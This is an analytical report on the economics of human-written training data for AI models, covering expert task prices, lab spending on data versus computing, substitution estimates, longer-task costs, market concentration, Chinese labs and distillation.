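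A model that grades its own attempts may share their mistakes. If it wrongly treats a type of contract as needing no witness, it will write that into the rubric and reward answers that agree, so training reinforces the error. A different model might catch the mistake, unless it was trained on much the same text. The main protection against such errors is having people who know the subject well check a sample. This method therefore reduces the number of expert hours needed more than the level of expertise.

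Foody puts Mercor's spending on running models at three times its employee salaries. Those salaries exclude pay for Mercor's experts, who are contractors, so the comparison doesn't show that models have taken over most of the work. In July 2026, The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* put the experts' pay at 60% to 70% of the company's $2 billion in annualised revenue, or $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion.

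That leaves $600 million to $800 million for everything else. If Mercor spent all of it on models and salaries, in a ratio of three to one, the models would cost $450 million to $600 million a year, at most half as much as the contractors. Mercor has other expenses, so the true figure is probably lower unless the company is losing money. Foody also says the spending on models makes the company's team "better at their jobs", so much of it may be unrelated to writing or grading tasks. Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled in four months, so cheaper and better models had not reduced the demand for experts.

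### How far can computing stand in for people?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to human data. If a developer who wants the same capability then uses about 10% more computing for each unit of data, the elasticity is one. If the elasticity is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, however cheap computing becomes. As computing gets cheaper, data's share of the budget grows if the elasticity is below one and shrinks if it is above one.

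Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that nobody has established these elasticities or how they vary by field. The Chinchilla law gives a rough figure for one part of the problem, the substitution between model size and text. If the law's exponents α and β are equal, the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 + α). Kim and colleagues quote 0.34 for α, which gives an elasticity of about 0.75, so a larger model is an imperfect substitute for missing text.

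With a fixed amount of text, the elasticity eventually falls to about zero. Chai and Xiong estimate that beyond a certain point, more computing raises the loss, whether the developer uses it for a larger model or for more passes over the text. The methods that Kim and colleagues tested shift that limit but don't remove it. They estimate that even unlimited computing could replace only about four-fifths of the text the standard method needs.

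In formal mathematics, the elasticity for post-training is probably above one, because stating a theorem takes little effort and a computer can check any number of attempts. It should be lower in software, where people still have to write tests that capture what users want. In law and management it is probably below one, since more attempts help little without someone who can tell which are good. It may be close to zero for a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, unless somebody first records what the nurse notices.

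These differences will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, $900 of automatically checked practice would cost about $56 after two years. If $800 of the $900 were expert wages, the total would still be about $806.

Past progress in training methods gives some reason to expect that bought human data will become easier to replace. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn more from each token. If that continues, a shortage of data shouldn't hold models back. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite several papers that describe a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck.

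Patel and Han's experiments with each year's datasets and model designs suggest that much of the progress that seems to come from better training methods comes from better data. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain they found, measured in doublings of efficiency, and developers can't rely on that part of the gain to replace data.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because developers got much of that better data by filtering free text, which takes computing and researchers' time but no payment to the writers. Once they have filtered out the bad text, better data has to come from models or people. In fields without an automatic check, people still have to judge which of the models' work is good.

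## Whether data costs would slow gains in capability

Frontier labs spend far less on human data than on computing, so the price of that data would have to rise a lot to set them back by more than a few months. Very long tasks may be the main exception. A task that takes a professional a month could cost tens of thousands of dollars to write and test, and the length of task that models can handle is growing faster than the labs' budgets.

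### What the labs spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025. Barber and Denain compare the Anthropic figure with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. On those figures, spending on data would be about one-nineteenth of spending on computing.

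That ratio of 1:19 combines figures from two companies and different years. If OpenAI's research computing cost about $9.5 billion in 2025, its ratio that year was closer to 1:10. The ratio also depends on which computing it includes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If that split still held in 2026, the final runs would cost about $1.9 billion, about twice as much as the data.

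Later reports put spending on computing higher. Claw Times, a minor site that relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI expects to spend about $30 billion on research computing in 2026 and $121 billion by 2028. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra puts the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025, but this total includes computing used to serve Anthropic's customers.

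Two other figures cover all research and development spending and do not separate data from other costs. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. This matches the computing projection for 2026 only by coincidence. R&D World gives $9.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

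| Spender and period | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year from September 2025 (discussed) | RL environments | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 (planned) | Data | About $1 billion |
| All labs, 2025 (rough estimate) | Training data | Over $10 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | All research and development | About $19 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projections) | Research computing | $19 billion to $30 billion |
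| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All research and development | $9.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | All computing, including for customers | $18.8 billion |

The estimate for all labs comes from *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge that cites investors and industry insiders and says about five companies account for most of the spending. If five companies had paid the whole $10 billion, each would have spent $2 billion on average. That is about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing that year, a much higher ratio than 1:19.

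But the $10 billion probably includes some double counting, because vendors hire from each other. Scale AI, for example, once asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Even individual vendors' revenue is uncertain. *Feeding the machine* puts Scale's for 2024 at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel say it was more than $1.4 billion. The $7 billion a year in *A Stargate for Data* is lower than the Verge figure but still far above what two labs spending $1 billion each would suggest.

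Chinese labs add little to the total. The six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

### Why cheap tasks can waste computing

If data costs so much less than computing, a lab might do better to spend more on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make this argument by estimating how much computing a lab spends on each task. They assume that the model writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, makes 64 attempts, and meets the same task in five training runs. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model:

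500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

When they wrote in August 2025, attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480. They expected attempts to become five times longer within a year, in line with a trend Epoch AI had measured.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing are complements, meaning each is worth more when a lab has plenty of the other. They compare spending $2,400 of computing on a $100 task to putting "cheap tires on a Ferrari". Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is easy to check with an example.

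Suppose half of $100 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. The table shows the cost per sound task, including the computing wasted on faulty ones.

| Computing per task | $100 tasks | $1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,160 | $1,640 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,780 |
| $2,400, but the lab drops faulty tasks after the first of five runs | $3,080 | $3,560 |

The cheap tasks are the better buy at $480 of computing, but the expensive ones are at $2,400. The argument is weaker if a lab can spot faulty tasks after one run, as in the last row, because it then wastes much less computing on them and the cheap tasks are again the better buy. Impossible tasks are fairly easy to spot because every attempt fails, but tasks with loopholes are harder because the model passes them.

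The $2,400 may also be too high. Customer prices include profit, so they measure the cost of training only if the lab could otherwise have sold the same computing. Prices differ between models, too. At the $4.25 per million output tokens that Meta charges for Muse Spark 1.3, the same calculation gives $680.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. The people Barber and Denain interviewed around the start of 2026 gave a range of $200 to $2,000. Typical prices were therefore still below the forecast, which had several months left to run. No comparable survey covers the second half of 2026.

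Some tasks may well cost that much by now. According to *Feeding the machine*, experts often spend ten hours or more on one rubric. If an expert earned $110 an hour and the vendor took a third of the price, a ten-hour rubric would cost $1,650, or $3,300 if half of all rubrics failed review. But computing has been getting cheaper, which weakens the case for expensive tasks. If attempts become five times longer in a year while the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the computing for each task costs only 25% more.

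### What a higher price of data would do

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. For data and computing, it is:

Y = [a × D^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the amount of useful training a lab gets. D and C are the amounts of data and computing, each set to 1 at today's level, and a is data's share of today's spending, which is 5% if labs spend $1 on data for every $19 on computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = D^a × C^(1−a).

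A lab that wants the most training for its money will respond to a higher price by using less data for each unit of computing. If the price of data relative to computing rises by a factor of r, the amount of data per unit of computing falls by a factor of r^σ. Each unit of data costs r times as much, so the ratio of data spending to computing spending changes by:

r ÷ r^σ = r^(1−σ)

If σ is 0.5 and the relative price rises tenfold, the ratio rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from 1:19 to about 3:19. The next table gives the results for other values of σ, along with how much more a lab would have to spend to get the same Y and how long that would delay a lab whose budget doubles every year.

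| σ | Data : computing | Data's share of spending | Extra cost of the same training | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 : 19 | 34% | 45% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 : 19 | 14% | 23% | 4 months |
| 1 | 1 : 19 | 5% | 12% | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.1 : 19 | 0.5% | 5% | 1 month |

At σ = 0 the lab pays the whole increase, and at σ = 2 it spends less on data than before. In every case, a tenfold price rise delays the lab by only months, because data starts as a small part of the budget. With a starting ratio of 1:5, as the industry-wide estimate suggests, the extra cost at σ = 0.5 would be 85% and the delay about 11 months.

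A steady fall in the price of computing matters more in the long run. Suppose computing gets four times cheaper every year while experts' wages stay the same. After four years, the price of data relative to computing would have risen 256-fold. At σ = 0.5, the lab would then spend almost as much on data as on computing. The cost of today's level of training would have fallen 84-fold at σ = 0.5 and 19-fold at σ = 0, compared with 256-fold if data had become cheaper at the same rate as computing. Progress would continue in both cases, but the lab would benefit much less from cheaper computing.

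The effect is also larger if labs can't get any more good data, which could happen in fields where tasks are hard to check. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much computing with the same data would give 6.9 times as much useful training. A hundred times as much computing would give only 16.8 times as much, and no amount of computing could give more than 20 times as much.

Spending patterns are weak evidence about the value of σ for human data and computing. Anthropic's computing expense grew 4.3-fold in a year, and Mercor's revenue grew to 3.4 times its 2025 rate. If total data spending grew about as fast as computing spending even though computing was getting cheaper, σ is probably close to one. But some of Mercor's growth may have come from customers that Scale AI lost after Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. The formula also uses one σ for all fields, although computing replaces human data easily in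 formal mathematics and hardly at all in some other fields.

### The cost of longer tasks

The calculations so far assume that the price of data rises once or that computing gets cheaper. A lab's costs could rise much faster if models needed ever longer tasks to train on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures task length with a "time horizon", which Kwa and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

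*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year and reach 160 hours, a working month, around August 2027.

Suppose a lab then wants 100,000 tasks that each take one working month. People in the data industry told The Verge that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run, so that number isn't unusual. If an expert has to do each task once to produce a reference answer, labour at $100 an hour costs $16,000 per task, or $1.6 billion for the whole set.

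The full price could be several times higher. Each accepted task would cost $96,000, and the set $9.6 billion, if a second expert also completed each task to check that it is possible, half the tasks failed review, and the vendor kept a third of the price. Wages could also be higher. At the $400 an hour that PYMNTS found for civil rights attorneys, the set would cost $6.4 billion even without the second expert, the failed tasks and the vendor's share.

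OpenAI could probably afford these sums, since $9.6 billion is about 8% of the $121 billion it reportedly expects to spend on research computing by 2028. But if tasks must be as long as the horizon, their cost grows tenfold every year.

| Date | Horizon if the trend continues | Labour for one task at $100 an hour | Labour for 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | $2,700 | $270 million |
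| November 2027 | 270 hours | $27,000 | $2.7 billion |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | $270,000 | $27 billion |
| November 2029 | 27,000 hours | $2.7 million | $270 billion |

No lab's budget is growing tenfold a year. The last figure is almost half of the $600 billion that OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend on computing in total by 2030, according to Torre News' *OpenAI resets spending expectations, tells investors compute target is around $600 billion* (2026). Long before its data bill grew that large, a lab would have to buy fewer tasks or find a cheaper way to make them.

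Long tasks also take a long time to produce. If one expert needs a month to complete a task and another needs a month to test it, the horizon will have grown by almost half before the task is ready. A vendor would have to start work on tasks well beyond current models and guess how fast the models will improve.

### Do labs need to pay for the whole month?

Scoring work can cost much less than doing it. A publisher can judge a manuscript in two days, even if it took the author a year to write. If an expert can write a task and a good rubric in 16 hours instead of a 160-hour working month, the labour cost of 100,000 tasks falls from $1.6 billion to $160 million.

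That saving depends on who applies the rubric. With 64 attempts at each task, an expert who spent two hours reading each one would need 128 hours, almost as long as doing the task. So a program or another model has to do most of the scoring. If no person has completed the task, nobody knows for certain that it is possible or that the rubric rewards the right answer. A lab could reduce this risk by basing tasks on finished projects, such as those in the archives of closed companies, where somebody has already paid for the month of work.

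Models may also learn from short tasks how to do longer ones. A price of $2,000 covers only about 12 hours of an expert's work, so most of the tasks in Barber and Denain's price range must have taken people much less than 27 hours. Yet models can now complete some tasks that take people 27 hours, so they must have learned from shorter tasks or from long ones that were cheap to make, such as changes to existing software.

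However, this evidence is mostly about software. METR's longest-horizon tasks have answers that are easy to check, and skills may not carry over as well to other work. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees called long-horizon tasks "the future direction", which suggests that labs don't expect short tasks to be enough. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly argues in *Feeding the machine* that if skills transferred as well as labs hope, labs should need less human data as models improve, but they are buying more than ever, for increasingly specific uses.

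Spending on data can rise even when what models learn in one field transfers well to others. If a lab can earn more money by using its models in new fields, it has good reason to buy data for them, though each field may need less data than the last. To tell whether weak transfer or expansion into more fields explains the spending, researchers would need to compare how many tasks an older and a newer model each need to reach the same standard in a field that neither has trained on.

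### A general slowdown

Progress has sped up on most public measures as labs moved from free text to paid tasks, which suggests that data costs aren't yet holding back AI as a whole. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown from 50 minutes in March 2025 to about six hours by November 2026, but it reached 27 hours. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

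Forecasters who follow these measures closely have also revised their predictions towards faster progress. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 in January, and a month later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the ones about software already felt "much too conservative". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

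Part of the acceleration may be temporary, because labs have been raising RL's share of computing from a low starting point and can't do so forever. Once RL takes up a large part of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and the price of tasks might then matter more.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on benchmarks exaggerates what models can do in practice. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The data suggest that models are improving more slowly at messy real work than at neatly defined tasks,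 but they don't show a general slowdown, because OpenAI's internal horizon still grew.

### Uneven progress

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Narrow capabilities include a lot of work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that better algorithms and more computing power could take models past human ability in that work while a shortage of data holds them back elsewhere.

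METR's newest results fit this pattern. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested. They also found that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

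The market for data is uneven too. Vendors told The Verge that demand was highest for work that is valuable and easy to check, led by software, then finance and consulting. Law was popular but had proved harder to check. Mercor's benchmark map shows test questions for 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare ones. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Occupations with larger total wages were more likely to be covered, so there were plenty of questions about lawyers' work but hardly any about the work of court clerks, whose jobs are similarly exposed to AI.

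That is what we would expect if the cost of writing tasks mattered, because a set of tasks for clerks costs nearly as much as one for lawyers and earns less. But at $1,300 each, 1,000 training tasks for each of the 923 occupations on the map would cost $1.2 billion, about what Anthropic discussed spending on RL environments in a year. A thousand tasks may be far too few, and many jobs involve physical work that can't be taught in an office simulation. Still, the price of ordinary tasks doesn't seem high enough to explain why coverage is so thin.

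The difficulty of scoring is a more likely explanation. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, told The Verge that RL "wants one reward function" and works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist. If she is right, a lab that got experts for free could still struggle to train a model to judge consulting reports well. Price and scoring are hard to separate, though, because a lab can often make scores more reliable by paying more experts to work out an agreed score.

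### No visible effect

Data costs may also have had an effect too small to see. By the formula above, a tenfold price rise would cause a delay of one to six months when data is 5% of spending, and there is no sign that prices have risen that much. Horizons double every 3.6 months and each measurement has large errors, so a delay of a month or two wouldn't show up.

Vendors' reports about 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. One founder told Barber and Denain that sales were limited by how fast the company could make good tasks, so customers were evidently willing to pay. Edwin Chen, the founder of the data company Surge AI, told The Verge that labs kept buying the older kinds of data as they added new ones. Mercor does expect AI labs to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91% now, according to 茄子, but that is because it plans to sell more to other businesses. Investors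 had worried about its dependence on a few customers.

If data costs start to hold labs back, data should take up a growing share of their research spending, unless they can easily replace it with computing. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the labs to publish how they divide that spending between staff, data and computing, which they list among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress.

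## Who can afford human data

A price that OpenAI or Anthropic would hardly notice can still be too high for other developers. Suppose four developers each want 10,000 training tasks at $1,000 per task: a frontier lab, a smaller lab, a company adapting an open model (one that anyone can download and modify) to its own work, and a university group. Each would pay $10 million.

### The same purchase for four developers

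Developers publish different things about their finances, so the table compares the $10 million with a different yardstick for each.

| Developer | Yardstick | $10 million compared with it | Computing to train on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Anthropic's research and development, first half of 2026: $9.7 billion | 0.1% | $24 million |
| Smaller lab | Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 (2024): about $5 million | 2 times | $1.4 million |
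| Company adapting an open model | A Mercor trial with 1,928 tasks: $1.9 million at this price | 5 times | $64,000 |
| University group | A small American research grant: about $600,000 | 17 times | $640 |

The frontier lab's computing cost is $2,400 per task, Erdil and colleagues' estimate for five training runs. The other developers make 64 attempts at each task in a single run. The smaller lab's attempts are as long as the frontier lab's but cost $4.25 per million tokens. The company pays $1 per million tokens for attempts of 100,000 tokens, and the university group pays 10 cents per million for attempts of 10,000 tokens.

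A frontier lab would spend more than twice as much on computing as on the tasks, while a university group would spend less on computing than on a single task. Small models are cheap to train, but a task costs the same whichever model is trained on it, so the price of human data matters most to the developers who spend the least on computing.

The US National Science Foundation has traditionally capped its small computing grants at about $600,000 over three years, and most of that pays for students and staff. A group could buy 60 tasks with a tenth of a grant that size. That might be enough to compare two ways of scoring answers, but not to teach a model a profession. University groups therefore rely mostly on free material, such as SWE-rebench's coding tasks.

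A company that adapts an open model can buy much less data than a frontier lab because it needs data for only one field. In the trial by Mercor, which sells this kind of data, training on the 1,928 tasks raised an open Qwen model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes. At $1,000 per task, each percentage point of improvement would have cost about $172,000, and the model still failed almost three-quarters of the test. Foody says such companies can train a model with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier", which is plausible for a narrow job.

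Some companies already do this. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes how Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Harvey also retrained two other Chinese models, one for checking mergers and one for searching a firm's files. The purchase can pay for itself if a company currently rents a model from a frontier lab. For example, halving a rental bill of $20 million a year would save $10 million in the first year.

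### What size buys

A large developer can spread the cost of data over more users. Data that costs $10 million works out to 10 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $1,000 per user for one with 10,000.

Those users also supply data. If 100 million people each type 20,000 tokens in a month, the company receives 2 trillion tokens that month. Zou's participants valued keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97 a month. Paying each user that amount would cost about $300 million a month, and the price users would accept is probably higher. A company whose terms let it train on conversations unless users object pays none of this. A newcomer with the same terms and 100,000 users would get a thousandth as much text.

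Most of that text is unchecked, and a smaller company with the right users may have more useful data. According to *Feeding the machine*, the maker of the coding tool Cursor noted that its users produce the kind of training data that labs pay for, and OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in buying it.

Large labs can also afford to sign exclusive contracts, which cost four to five times as much as shared ones, or to buy part of a vendor. But Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop using Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it. Rival labs feared that Meta would learn what they were working on. Owning part of a vendor may therefore drive its other customers to different vendors instead of cutting off their supply.

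Legal risk also favours large labs. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was painful but survivable, at about 15% of what it spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. A small lab that used the same books would risk bankruptcy, since $1.5 billion is 300 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

### How few the buyers are

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. 茄子 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the main customers, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The 91% figure does not show how much each customer paid.

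Other evidence also suggests that the group of buyers is small. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 data deals and found the market "relatively concentrated", and the investors and insiders in *Feeding the machine* thought that roughly five companies did most of the spending.

A vendor with so few customers is in a weak position when one of them leaves. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers of data-labelling companies have also cut their spending from time to time. This gives large labs some power to hold prices down and gives vendors a reason to look for smaller customers. Mercor expects that by 2028 it will earn more revenue from AI start-ups and large businesses combined than from foundation model companies.

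### Cheaper ways to buy

Smaller developers can save the most by buying shared tasks instead of exclusive ones. If exclusive tasks cost $1,000 each, shared ones should cost $200 to $250, so 10,000 of them would cost $2 million to $2.5 million. Vendors may also be able to sell old tasks to developers with weaker models, which can still learn from tasks a frontier lab's model has mastered. The newest tasks could be too hard for those models.

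Free data limits what vendors can charge, because a buyer won't pay much for something only slightly better. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe public collections such as Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank as a competitive baseline for the market. Free data helps buyers less in fields such as law and management, where little of it shows how people do the work.

Developers can also hire where wages are lower. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan ($14 to $71) per task. Even at the top rate, pay for 10,000 tasks would total about $710,000. Checking and management would add to that, and the tasks may be simpler than those American labs buy for $1,000.

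### The Chinese market in 2026

The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend a combined $500 million a year with American data firms, an average of about $83 million each. A $10 million purchase would take 12% of that average. Forbes got the $500 million estimate second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

Chinese labs differ in how much data they buy. People in the industry told Huxiu that DeepSeek had created a job specifically for buying data, that Moonshot rarely bought any, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases in 2026. One source said that nine in ten DeepSeek researchers worked on data. The claim about Moonshot seems to conflict with the research firm SemiAnalysis's view, reported by EconoTimes, that environments from Surge AI played a major role in improving one of Moonshot's models.

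Some labs may make their own data because the data they can buy is poor. bayesiansapien (2026), summarising an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that Chinese labs preferred to build their own RL data and environments because they found the data industry's products relatively poor. tomwong001 writes in *The data industry is still immature* that researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams to help them.

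Investors now expect outside suppliers to grow. In September, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. The Chinese government is also encouraging the industry. In June, its National Data Administration called for experts to take a larger part in producing training data.

Computing is a bigger financial problem for Chinese developers than data. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026). The $500 million spent with American data firms is about 0.4% of that. Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of the infrastructure spending. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (quoted in Stan, *China’s AI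 financing gap*, 2026).

American vendors nevertheless want more of this market. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In August, Forbes put Chinese labs' share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, which must be less than $13 million. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to Roko's Basilisk, which retells the Forbes report.

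Mercor could lose business at home because of the expansion. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports US congressman Michael McCaul's warning that data companies must stop working for China if they want American government contracts. In December, the founders of the rival vendors Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. The Russian site RB.RU, also retelling Forbes, reports that Mercor's chief executive said these sales made up less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy American models.

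If American vendors withdrew, Chinese labs would probably hire more experts at home. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) sees no fundamental obstacle to this, since China has plenty of capable experts. Beren suspects that Chinese labs use less human data mainly because copying from other models is far cheaper.

### How much distillation passes on

In distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to one model, the teacher, removes the bad answers, and trains another model, the student, to imitate the rest. At an average of 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 answers would cost $425 at Muse Spark 1.3's standard price, or $1,500 at Grok 4's. An answer is worth less than a task with a reliable scorer, but the $10 million purchase costs thousands of times as much as these answers.

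Researchers measure what the student learns by the share of the gap it closes:

gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

A student that improves from 40 to 70 when its teacher scores 80 has closed 75% of the gap. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used this measure on a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the original.

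Larger student models can follow more of the teacher's reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whether students could continue partial solutions written by a teacher. On average, a 0.6-billion-parameter model recovered 71% of them and a 4-billion-parameter model recovered 92%. The larger student also gained less from distillation, presumably because it could already do more without help.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), much stronger teachers generally produced better students, but on some reasoning tasks at least one student did worse after distillation than before. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) adds that a student can match its teacher's test score without keeping abilities that the test doesn't measure.

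All the student models here with stated sizes were tiny by commercial standards, so these results are weak evidence about large models. Kimi K3 may offer a better test. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot claimed K3 rivalled leading American models on certain tasks and denied that its performance came from distillation.

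British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability that month. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did in about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. If Moonshot did distil Fable, much of this ability did not carry over. But Moonshot may have copied other skills, or none, and the models also differ in computing power and training data.

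A White House memo in April claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the hacking ability of GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, as a counterexample.

Distillation also can't supply everything a developer needs. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distils, says that labs mostly use it as a starting point and that the large gains come from RL on tasks with checkable answers. The model therefore still needs tasks to practise on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps labs with less computing catch up, and that only faster innovation could let them overtake. Catching up is still valuable to a developer that only wants to sell a cheaper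 product.

### How labs restrict copying

Distilling a rival's commercial model usually breaks its terms of use, as Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* points out. Labs can close accounts that appear to be collecting training data, and several show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a copier less to imitate. But copiers can be hard to detect, because they can spread their requests over many accounts and ordinary customers also send thousands of questions.

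Leading American labs have therefore sought help from each other and from the government. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Bloomberg called the American labs' cooperation on the problem a "rare collaboration", according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai. In July, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions would be "on the agenda" for companies that steal intellectual property through distillation.

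It isn't clear how much the copying has mattered. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the operations Anthropic described "very mixed", though it says distillation can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular area. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying, but analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) say copying isn't the only explanation for their progress.

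Developers can avoid the dispute by learning from an open model whose licence allows it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its own model. Expert knowledge that one lab paid for can therefore pass through several models and reach developers who never paid an expert. This helps newcomers but makes an exclusive contract less valuable to the lab that signed it. If copying became easy enough, labs would have less reason to pay for new human data, although their spending so far shows no sign of this.

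### Wider access and fairer pay

Governments or charities could help smaller developers by paying for data that anyone can use. If 100 university groups shared the $10 million set of tasks, it would cost each group $100,000. China is already moving in this direction. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a draft government policy to increase the quantity and quality of training datasets for various industries.

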